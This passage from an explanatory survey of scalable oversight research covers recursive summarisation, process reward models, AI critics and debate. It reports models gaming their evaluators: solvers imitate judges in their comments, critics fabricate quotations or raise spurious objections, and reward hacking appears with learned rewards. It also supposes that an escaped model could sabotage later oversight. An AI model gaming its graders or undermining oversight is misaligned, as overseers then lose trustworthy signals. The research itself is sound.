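| Top | The summaries from the third level | 384 tokens | 1 |

The model also saw earlier summaries from the same level, so that it could follow the story.

Labellers first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and Wu and colleagues used these comparisons for ordinary RLHF. The labellers judged coverage, accuracy and coherence, allowing for length, and at higher levels they also considered larger themes. They always judged a summary against its direct input. This was the book's text at the lowest level but only other summaries at higher levels, so a faithful summary of an inaccurate one counted as good.

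A labeller took more than 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it. Together, this took over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks.

For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent to be in the model's training data. Two people read each book, wrote summaries and rated the model's summaries on a seven-point scale. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, and some human summaries received the same scores. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and many read like lists of events.

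Training on the upper levels did not help. A model trained only on the opening of each book, up to the first second-level summary, did about as well on whole books as one trained on the full tree. The last model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it, and Wu and colleagues could not explain why.

### Flaws that appear only in the whole

Suppose that in chapter 3 of a mystery novel the gardener mentions that he is left-handed, and in chapter 30 this identifies him as the murderer. A good summary of chapter 3 leaves the remark out, and an evaluator who has read only that chapter is right to approve it. But by chapter 30 the detail is missing from the model's input, so the model can't explain in the final summary how the detective solved the case, even though every judgment along the way was correct.

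Wu and colleagues name mystery novels as a likely weak point and report a similar failure with *Pride and Prejudice*. In one passage, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The model had only that passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal, but the chapter makes clear that he is asking her to dance.

A theme can also disappear when each chapter only hints at it. Suppose each of 20 chapters contains a hint of growing resentment worth 0.2 on some scale of importance, and chapter summaries include only details worth at least 0.5. Every chapter summary omits the hint, although together the hints are worth 4. The training procedure could not correct this because it rewarded each summary separately and did not penalize a bottom-level summary for omitting a detail that a higher-level one needed.

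The same problem affects shorter texts. One paragraph of a letter to a landlord might say that the tenant left the flat undamaged, while a later one offers to pay for a broken window, even though each paragraph is fine alone. Checking every pair of paragraphs would take 45 checks for 10 paragraphs and 19,900 for 200, and could still miss contradictions that involve three or more. Debate between AI systems has a related difficulty with long arguments, because a flaw may be hard to locate in any single step.

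Wu and colleagues would have preferred to use the lower summaries as an aid and let evaluators return to the book when something seemed wrong. This was impractical because the models available to them could process only 2,048 tokens at once. Newer models can process whole books, but a human evaluator still has to know where in the book to check.

### How small errors grow

Even when a task divides cleanly, mistakes can build up from one level to the next. Suppose each answer depends on two answers from the level below, and each step goes wrong with probability ε even when its inputs are right. An answer L levels above the simplest questions then involves 2^(L+1) − 1 steps, so if any mistake spoils the result, it is correct with probability

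$$(1-\varepsilon)^{\,2^{L+1}-1}.$$

| Levels above the simplest questions | Steps involved | Correct if ε = 1% | Correct if ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 15 | 86.0% | 98.5% |
| 5 | 63 | 53.1% | 93.9% |

This is too pessimistic for most real tasks, because not every mistake matters and later steps can correct some of them. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell only slightly from each level to the next. Some of their programs also checked for errors. The program that searched for the shortest path through a network, for example, compared two candidate first steps and kept the better one.

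The losses were larger with books. Whole-book summaries got much lower ratings than the summaries at any single level of the tree, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from one level to the next. Poor lower-level summaries also made the feedback used to train the higher levels less reliable, because labellers agreed with one another less often when the text they worked from was less coherent.

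Leike and colleagues left open whether training could dampen such errors instead of amplifying them. They suggested, among other things, using several models. If three models attempt each step independently and each fails 1% of the time, a majority fails only about 0.03% of the time, and the chance of a correct answer after five levels rises from 53% to 98%. This assumes that the models fail independently, which copies of the same model are unlikely to do.

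### Checking one step at a time

Evaluating a mathematical solution is easier to divide into subtasks than evaluating fiction, because a solution is sound if every step is. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared two kinds of reward model for mathematical solutions. An *outcome reward model* is trained to predict whether the final answer is right, while a *process reward model* is trained to predict whether each step is right. The process reward model scores a solution by multiplying together the steps' probabilities of being correct.

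OpenAI's labellers checked model-written solutions step by step, stopping at the first mistake, and produced about 800,000 step labels for 75,000 solutions. Lightman and colleagues mostly showed them solutions that had a wrong final answer but that the current process reward model rated highly, because the reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each. They estimated from smaller experiments that labels on solutions selected this way were 2.6 times as useful as labels on random solutions.

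In a test of the reward models, a language model wrote many solutions to each problem, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. The process reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it did so 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

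The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so this comparison was not quite fair. Lightman and colleagues therefore used the large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained small reward models on identical solutions. Step labels still produced better reward models at every amount of data they tested. They did not use the reward models to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiments don't show how well a process reward model resists exploitation by a policy trained against it.

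*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) explains why the Chinese company DeepSeek abandoned process reward models early in its work on R1, a reasoning model released in 2025. The researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They also concluded that a learned process reward inevitably leads to reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports reward hacking with a learned helpfulness reward too, and says the hacking made the model worse at complex reasoning. For mathematics, DeepSeek instead used rules that check the final answer and the format.

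Step labels are also expensive, so researchers have looked for automatic ones. The usual method has a model finish the solution several times from a given step and marks the step as good if enough attempts reach the right answer. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) saves computation by using binary search to find the first mistake. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) points out that this kind of labeling marks a correct step as bad if the model is too weak to finish the problem, and a wrong step as good if the model later corrects the mistake, as newer reasoning models often do.

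In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), reward models trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels were the best at locating errors, even though they had the least training data. But they were the worst at choosing among eight complete solutions, where models trained on automatic labels did best. This is probably because automatic labels measure the chance of reaching the right answer, which is what matters when choosing a solution.

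Researchers are still interested in rewarding individual steps because rewarding only the final answer has a drawback. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that it teaches models to guess an answer and check it instead of deriving it. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), adding checks of the reasoning to the reward improved first-attempt accuracy by 4–5% on problems harder than those in training. One version that worked well rewarded a right answer only if the reasoning also passed, much like the conditioned length reward in the GDPO experiments. *VeriGate* (2026) treats the main problem as how to add step rewards without losing the reliability of outcome checks.

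These methods suit mathematics better than tasks nobody can judge. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that the labels from one automatic labelling method still depend on the final answer. Without a known answer, developers must go back to asking people to judge each step.

### Specialists who can only say no

Some problems resist division into steps but fall between fields of expertise. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient, yet be sure that it isn't heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use such judgments to measure a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Each of the K options belongs to one specialist's field:

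1. For each question, pick one of the K specialists at random.
2. Ask her only whether the answer lies in her field.
3. If she says yes, record her option as the correct answer, which gives an *ordinary label*.
4. If she says no, record it as a wrong answer, which gives a *complementary label*.

Let A be the model's accuracy and q the share of complementary labels for which the model avoids the rejected option. A right answer always avoids it. A wrong answer is one of K − 1 wrong options, and the specialist was equally likely to have rejected any of them, so it avoids the rejected one with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). Therefore

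$$q = A + (1-A)\,\frac{K-2}{K-1}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad A=(K-1)\,q-(K-2).$$

With four options and q = 0.9, the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.70, and nobody has to know any of the correct answers to calculate it.

The estimate is less precise than one from ordinary labels, because the formula multiplies any error in q by K − 1. Matching the precision of one ordinary label takes

$$1+\frac{K-2}{A}$$

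complementary labels, or about 3.9 in the example. With 300 labels of either kind, the standard error would be 2.6 percentage points for ordinary labels and 5.2 for complementary ones.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on Japanese financial reports, where a language model had to identify a company's industry, and on medical abstracts, where it had to identify the category of disease. They generated the specialists' answers from the known correct answers, so no real specialists took part. The table gives the estimated accuracies and their average standard errors in percentage points. The last row shows the two estimates combined, weighted by their precision.

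| Labels | Finance, 496 reports | Finance, 3,269 reports | Medical abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 19.4% ± 7.1 | 21.7% ± 2.9 | 70.4% ± 1.0 |
| Complementary only | 10.8% ± 16.5 | 26.6% ± 5.9 | 68.8% ± 1.1 |
| Both | 18.0% ± 6.5 | 22.6% ± 2.6 | 69.7% ± 0.7 |

Complementary labels add little in finance because there are 16 industries. At an accuracy of 20%, it takes 71 complementary labels to replace one ordinary label, but the procedure produces only 15 for each ordinary label.

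Yin and colleagues also used complementary labels to design AI agents. Two existing search programs, ADAS and AFlow, have a language model invent procedures for solving problems and keep those that score well. With scores from complementary labels, both programs found procedures that beat hand-designed ones on science questions, mathematics problems and the medical abstracts. They ran each search with q and with the corrected accuracy and reported whichever did better, which somewhat inflates the results. The comparison with hand-designed procedures also doesn't show how much the searches lost by using weaker labels. The searches changed only the procedures, not a model's parameters.

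A simpler way to test a single model is to send each question to the specialist responsible for the option the model chose. If specialists can confirm answers in their own field, as the procedure assumes, a yes or no shows whether the model was right, so each reply gives as much information as an ordinary label. Choosing specialists at random makes more sense when many models are tested on the same labels, as in the agent searches.

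Specialists' mistakes also have a large effect on the estimated accuracy. Suppose there are four options, the true accuracy is 70%, and specialists wrongly say no to 10% of the cases in their own field. Only about 3% of the complementary labels are then wrong, but the estimate falls to 64%.

The method needs a fixed list of options. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems could be put in that form, for example by asking the engineer responsible for each component of a product whether a bug comes from it. If the bug comes from two components that work separately but not together, each engineer could truthfully say no, because the fault, as with the mystery novel, would lie in no single part.

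### Ignorance or different values

Dividing a task also makes it easier to see why evaluators disagree. Suppose seven of ten evaluators prefer a letter that cites a statute to a more cautious one because they don't know that the statute covers only commercial leases. If the same ten split six to four between a firm letter and a soft one, they may all understand both letters but want different things. A pooled reward model learns the majority's preference in both cases.

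One way to tell them apart is to supply the missing information and ask again. If nine of the ten choose the cautious letter after reading what the statute covers, the original split was mostly due to ignorance. If the split over firmness stays at six to four after everyone has read how landlords usually respond, it more likely reflects values. Evaluators can also answer the factual question ("Does this statute apply?") separately from the question of preference ("If both letters were accurate, which would you send?").

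Neither test is conclusive. New information can mislead people, and participants in a study by Recchia and colleagues grew more confident after searching the web even when the answers they were checking were wrong. It also helps to give evaluators questions with known answers and compare the judgments of people who score equally well. If they still disagree, and tenants mostly take one side and landlords the other, the more likely explanation is a difference in values.

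When the disagreement is due to ignorance, competent evaluators should count for more. Suppose evaluator i is right with probability pᵢ, the evaluators err independently, and both answers are equally likely to be correct beforehand. Each vote then multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), so the best weight for a vote is

$$w_i=\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

A lawyer who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and a layperson who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. It takes six such laypeople to outvote the lawyer.

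These weights make no sense for a disagreement over values, because there is no correct answer against which to measure pᵢ. If lawyers tend to like firm letters, weighting by legal knowledge would give every tenant a firmer letter than she wants. The methods for groups and individuals apply instead, such as giving people different answers or setting a minimum level for each person's welfare.

Screening evaluators raises the same issue. Lightman and colleagues admitted only labellers who agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. This is sensible for mathematics, but on questions of tone or politics it would select people who share the researchers' opinions.

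Many tasks involve both kinds of disagreement. Christiano and colleagues discuss choosing between two designs for a public transport system. Subquestions about building costs or likely delays have factual answers, but combining those answers requires deciding how to compare benefits and which risks are acceptable. The researchers hope that the model, X, will learn these value judgments from the human, H, who combines the answers. If it does, it learns that person's values. Engineers could instead estimate the costs, with their estimates weighted by past accuracy, while residents decide how much a shorter journey is worth to them. Leike and colleagues explicitly leave aside the question of whose preferences a model should follow.

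### Evaluators who make the same mistakes

The formula for weights assumes independent errors, as does the hope that several attempts at each step will keep errors from growing. Evaluators who read the same sources, or ask the same AI model for help, tend to make the same mistakes. If n evaluators' scores have equally large errors and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging the scores reduces the error only as much as

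$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent evaluators would. With ρ = 0.2, 25 evaluators are worth 4.3 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than 5.

Majority votes have the same problem. If five evaluators are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 94% of the time. If a shared misconception makes all five wrong on 10% of questions, and they err independently on the rest, the majority is right only 89% of the time, even though each evaluator is still right 80% of the time overall. Adding more evaluators can't raise that figure above 90%, whereas it would approach 100% if all errors were independent.

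The sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues seems to show this effect. Combining the exam answers of four participants, who all used the same chatbot, raised accuracy only from 75% to 78%. If their mistakes had been independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, a simple vote among the four would have been right about 92% of the time. The chatbot may not explain the whole difference, since some questions may have been hard for everybody with or without it.

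Panels of AI models are especially likely to share errors. In iterated amplification, copies of the model X answer all the subquestions, so if X wrongly treats a statute as covering residential leases, every copy will make the same mistake. Leike and colleagues also allow the helpers to share parameters with the model they help evaluate, or even to be copies of it. A helper would then probably miss the mistakes that model is most likely to make.

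Evaluators on a panel can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. A developer can measure this by including questions with known answers and comparing how often two evaluators make the same mistake with how often they would by chance. Models from different companies, or people with different training, may share fewer mistakes. A specialist from another field can catch errors that everyone else on the panel shares, even if she is less accurate than they are on average.

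## AI critics and debate

A *critic* is a model that points out flaws in another model's output for an evaluator to check. This can help because confirming a flaw is often easier than finding it. For example, a tenant who would never have questioned the statute cited in a letter a model drafted for her can confirm the mistake in a minute if a critic quotes the line that limits the statute to commercial leases. *Debate* trains two models against each other and rewards each for exposing the other's errors.

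### Critics for summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). The models learned by imitating people's critiques, without reinforcement learning. In one training example, a summary sets a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique adds that the kingdom is in a video game. Labellers then listed every flaw they could find in a summary, either unaided or with up to eight of the model's critiques to read.

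Labellers listed about 50% more flaws with the critiques than without. They found at least one flaw in 78% of model-written summaries, up from 54%, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

Labellers might list more flaws with AI critiques simply because they accept false critiques. Saunders and colleagues therefore asked people to write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques. The people who wrote the summaries agreed that 71% of the flaws listed by assisted labellers were valid, compared with 73% for unaided labellers. The critiques therefore helped without making labellers much more gullible, but assisted labellers still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

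Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticize. But the models could detect flaws that their critiques did not convey to the evaluator. Saunders and colleagues also trained the models to predict whether a summary had any flaw. Using this prediction to pick the best of several summaries yielded better summaries than using people's judgments of how severe the flaws described in the critiques were, and the gap did not clearly narrow as models grew.

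### CriticGPT

Training a critic with RLHF runs into the problem it is supposed to solve, because people who can't find a bug can't easily tell which critique of the program is better. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, got round this by planting bugs:

1. A contractor edits a program that a model wrote, inserts a subtle bug and describes it. An existing critic should miss the bug in at least one of three attempts.
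2. The same contractor, who knows where the bug is, rates several critiques of the program.
3. Ordinary RLHF then trains the critic on these ratings.

CriticGPT is a critic model related to GPT-4. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse, probably because contractors agreed less about which critiques were good.

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs planted in the programs than they did. Other contractors, who didn't know who wrote each critique, preferred the model's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on naturally occurring errors.

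CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. To control this, McAleese and colleagues sampled 28 critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of

$$r(\text{critique}) + c \times (\text{number of passages criticised}),$$

where r is the reward model's score. A higher c produces longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more false claims. They couldn't say which c would produce the best labels for RLHF, because finding out would mean collecting data and training a policy separately for each value.

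The right balance between catching errors and avoiding false alarms depends partly on how common errors are. Suppose one letter in ten contains a serious legal error, and a critic reports an error in 80% of those letters and in 20% of the rest. Out of 100 letters, it correctly flags 8 and wrongly flags 18. A tenant who can't check the warnings will either mark down 18 good letters or learn to ignore the critic.

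Reviewers do better when they can check the warnings. In another test, contractors received CriticGPT's critique as a draft, which they could cut, edit or extend. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. Their critiques were more thorough than those people wrote alone and had fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's. Recchia and colleagues found much less benefit when people questioned a chatbot, perhaps because a comment about a specific line of code is easier to check than a general answer.

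McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a flaw that substantially lowered the rating. Second contractors who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques found such a flaw in 6% of cases. Some of this difference may come from the critic selecting which answers to review, which is also useful.

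None of this shows that critics lead to better policies. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would improve the trained policy, but did not train a policy to test this. They point out that a critic could also introduce new, consistent biases into the labels, which a policy can exploit more easily than random mistakes. Their programs were short, and they did not study bugs spread across many lines, which are the hardest to point to in a comment.

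### How debate works

An evaluator who doubts a critic's warning has nobody to turn to. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed giving her a second model that gains by exposing the first one's mistakes:

1. Two models receive a question, and each proposes an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human *judge* decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
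4. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, and both models train on this reward by playing many such games against each other.

*AI safety via debate* rests on the claim that, in a debate, lying is harder than refuting a lie. A debater defending a false conclusion must make at least one false statement. The opponent can attack that statement, forcing the liar to defend it with a more specific one, until they are disputing something the judge can check. An honest debater faces the same attacks but can answer each one truthfully.

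Suppose debater A argues over ten pages that a tenant will get her deposit back, and debater B replies that the main statute A relies on covers only commercial leases. A must either give up the statute or insist that it covers the tenant's flat. If A insists, B quotes the sentence that defines which leases the statute covers, and the judge has to read only that sentence instead of the ten pages.

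Debate saves the judge a lot of work on long arguments. If a conclusion rests on ten claims, each of those on ten more, and so on for five levels, there are 100,000 claims at the bottom level. A debate follows a single path down, so the judge checks only one of them.

Irving and colleagues compare debate with results in complexity theory, where a judge with limited time can check the answer to any question in NP if someone supplies a short proof. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is a much larger class. In a board game, for example, a proof that White can force a win may have to cover an enormous number of possible replies, but two perfect players can settle the question by playing one game.

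Perfect play may require far more computation than any model has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) therefore proposes debates that an honest side can win with limited computation, even against an opponent with much more.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels, and two debaters chose which ones to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. This was an easy case for debate, because the debaters couldn't lie about the pixels they showed.

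### Obfuscated arguments

The honest debater can refute a false argument only if they can find the flaw. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people, with human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to locate. They called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*.

In a standard example, x is the product of two different 300-digit primes, but A claims that x is prime. A divides the possible values of the smaller prime factor into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of x. Nine of these claims are true and one is false. B can run a fast test that proves x is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them is beyond any existing computer. B can therefore show that one of the ten claims is false, but not which one.

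A can't tell either, and doesn't need to. If B challenges a range at random, it has a one in ten chance of picking the false claim. If A then divides that range into ten smaller ones, B's chance of picking the false claim both times is one in a hundred. After a few rounds, the judge almost always checks a true claim, and A wins.

The judge could reject any argument that is too long to check in full, but would then also reject sound long arguments, which the judge cannot distinguish from flawed ones. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that long arguments are hard to avoid because a computation that is short for an AI system may be far too long to write out in steps that a person can judge.

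Barnes and Christiano had no solution. They thought the problem might also limit iterated amplification, which similarly builds its answers from many smaller ones.

### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw:

1. A *prover* breaks its claim into subclaims.
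2. An *estimator* gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks the subclaim whose probability it considers most mistaken.
4. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and the process repeats until the judge can check the claim directly.

Both sides receive rewards in every round, and the prover gains by exposing bad estimates. In the example with prime numbers, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. The estimate for the false claim is badly wrong, but the prover can't exploit this without finding the factor. If the prover picks a claim at random, the estimates are right on average, so it gains nothing by hiding the flaw.

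This protection also makes it harder to prove some true claims. Suppose x is prime, and the prover divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges, claiming that each contains no factor. The estimator may be unable to tell this case from one in which a single range contains a factor, so it gives each claim a 99.9% chance of being true. Every estimate is almost exactly right, so the honest prover has nothing to correct, but the conclusion that x is prime remains in doubt.

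The guarantee therefore requires *stability*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not greatly change whether the main claim holds. A conclusion that holds as long as 700 of 1,000 pieces of evidence are right could be stable. A proof that fails if any one of its 1,000 steps is wrong doesn't meet the requirement, unless a more robust argument exists for the same conclusion.

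*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) lists two further assumptions. The claim must break down, in a manageable number of levels, into pieces the judge can verify, and the estimator must respond as well as possible to the prover's strategy. If all three assumptions hold, an honest prover gains on average and a dishonest one loses.

Guan and Hou then tried to train models to play this game, using questions about long stories. The prover and the estimator both started as a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and two commercial models took the place of the judge. The estimator trained on its squared error, (y − p)², where p is its estimate and y is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one. The prover trained with GRPO.

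Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the original model hardly rose. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support.

Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain it. Their evidence is weak. The prover barely changed, so we can learn little from it about which strategies the rewards encourage, and they themselves list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes. They also didn't test arguments with hidden flaws, which are the reason for using this kind of debate.

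### What the judge can see

Many early experiments gave the debaters a story that the judge couldn't read. The debaters argued for different answers to a question about the story and could show the judge quotations from it. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer unopposed.

Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate worked better than consultancy when judges hadn't read the story they were asked about. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) let weaker judges see the whole problem in mathematics, coding, logic and image tasks, and found smaller gains from debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest that part of the benefit in the earlier work came from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments better. Quotations help a judge who hasn't read the story, but they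 are less useful to one who has read all of a legal argument and still can't tell whether it works.

The results depended on the debaters, even when the story was hidden from the judge. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found no significant improvement from debates of one or two turns. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested whether debaters become more useful as they learn to win. The researchers used a variant of DPO to train models on debates about stories hidden from the judges, and judges became more accurate as the debaters improved. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk that covers this work, debate was the only method tested in which stronger debaters made judges significantly more accurate. This supports the claim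 that truth has an advantage in debate, at least when a debater can prove a point by quoting the text.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

Elasky and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the judge sees everything but is weaker than the debaters. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. A program could check every answer, so they knew when the judge was right.

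One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, solved the problem and argued for its solution. Another copy, the critic, could agree or disagree. The judge then labelled the solution right or wrong. In consultancy, the judge saw the solution and the proposer's arguments, but there was no critic.

Accuracy would be a misleading measure of a judge that approves everything. If 70% of solutions are correct, such a judge is 70% accurate but never catches an error. Elasky and colleagues therefore used *macro-F1*, which averages a score for identifying correct solutions and a score for identifying incorrect ones. The judge that approves everything would get 0.82 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, for an average of 0.41.

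The table shows how many points debate added to macro-F1 compared with consultancy. The last column, based on a review of transcripts, gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked for itself (consultancy → debate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
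| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

A simpler prompt for the judge improved consultancy, which reduced the gain for the first pair to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues consider this figure more reliable, so the gains across the three successful pairs range from about 7 to 16 points.

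In those three pairs, the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while it rejected right ones about as often as before. This is useful for training because approving a wrong solution trains the policy to repeat it, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions hold:

- The critic is better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is after seeing only the solution.
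- The judge treats the critic's statement as a claim to check. In the two pairs where debate failed, judges tended to summarise what the critic had said.

In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, so it had nothing useful to add. The debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairs, so that alone isn't enough for success.

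With only five pairs, though, the evidence can't separate the effects of the two conditions, because both held in three pairs and neither held in the other two. The successful pairs also contained the most capable models, so general ability might explain some of the result. A developer can measure how much better the critic is than the judge only on problems with known answers, and would have to assume that the same holds on problems nobody can check.

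A single critique produced almost all of the benefit. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later exchanges, the judge's performance did not measurably change, and its verdicts in the successful pairs stayed the same 94% to 99% of the time. Extra computation doesn't explain the gain on code, because adding a second consultant did not match it. The judge benefited from an independent opinion about whether the solution was wrong.

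In the successful pairs, the judges' scores were within 3 points of the critics' own, so a developer could have got labels of about the same quality by using the critics' judgments directly. A separate judge matters when the critic has an incentive to mislead, but these critics were free to agree and weren't trained to win debates. The experiment shows that a weak judge can benefit from a helpful critic, but it didn't test whether the judge could resist one that had learned to exploit it.

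### Larger gaps in ability

Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes as the overseen system becomes stronger. They used four games: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, a search for backdoors in code, and a wargame. They expressed differences in ability as Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If one player has a rating g points higher than another, its chance of winning is

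$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-g/400}},$$

which is 76% for a gap of 200 points and 91% for a gap of 400. At any given gap, as Elasky and colleagues summarise the results, debate had the highest success rate of the four. But success fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

A developer could try to keep each gap small by having a trusted model oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. This reduces the risk at each step but adds steps. Suppose oversight across one large gap works 40% of the time. If two smaller steps each work 70% of the time, the chain works 49% of the time. Four steps at 90% give 66%, but ten steps at 95% give only 60%. The best number of steps depends on how quickly the success rate rises as the gaps shrink. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but a model that has escaped proper oversight might sabotage every later step.

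### Training on debate rewards

A judge that labels a fixed set of answers more accurately may still fail once a policy learns to exploit it. To test this, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training.

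The same policy learned to write solutions as the solver and to argue that they were wrong as the critic. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. Kenton and colleagues used the known answers to measure the results but not to train the debaters. For comparison, they trained one policy on the judge's votes without a critic and another on the known answers.

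| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's votes and the known answers. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising after its accuracy peaked and began to fall. The solver learned to add comments that imitated the judge or a critic, and did so in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the extra two points because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

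Debate also trained the solver more slowly, using a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch. This may explain some of the delay in exploiting the judge, although slower training alone would not obviously explain the higher peak.

Two simpler changes to the judging failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better, as RLHF does, led the policy to exploit the judge even faster. Making the solver number its steps lowered the peak and did not prevent the decline.

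The critic can exploit the judge as well. In early runs, the judge favoured length, so the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won nearly every debate. Kenton and colleagues prevented this with limits of up to 150 words, but such limits also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. They expect debate training to produce this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the players. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which solvers became more accurate while critics learned to win with spurious objections.

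Even with word limits, the critic became less honest during training. It often conceded early on but rarely did later, and it sometimes quibbled over the wording of a problem. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference, because it still earned more reward by attacking them.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The critic began to invent quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, and accuracy came close to the normal judge's with one critique. Rebuttals may therefore matter more in training than in Elasky and colleagues' tests, because training can teach critics to invent evidence.

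It is less clear whether the critic needs training at all. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in 2026 without training a model. The group generated 50 solutions to each problem, with 50 critiques of each solution, and had a judge score every combination. It then imitated training by favouring whatever scored best. If N solutions are ranked from worst to best, the one in position k is the best of n random draws with probability

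$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{n}-\left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^{n}.$$

With N = 50 and n = 10, the top solution's probability rises from 2% to 18%.

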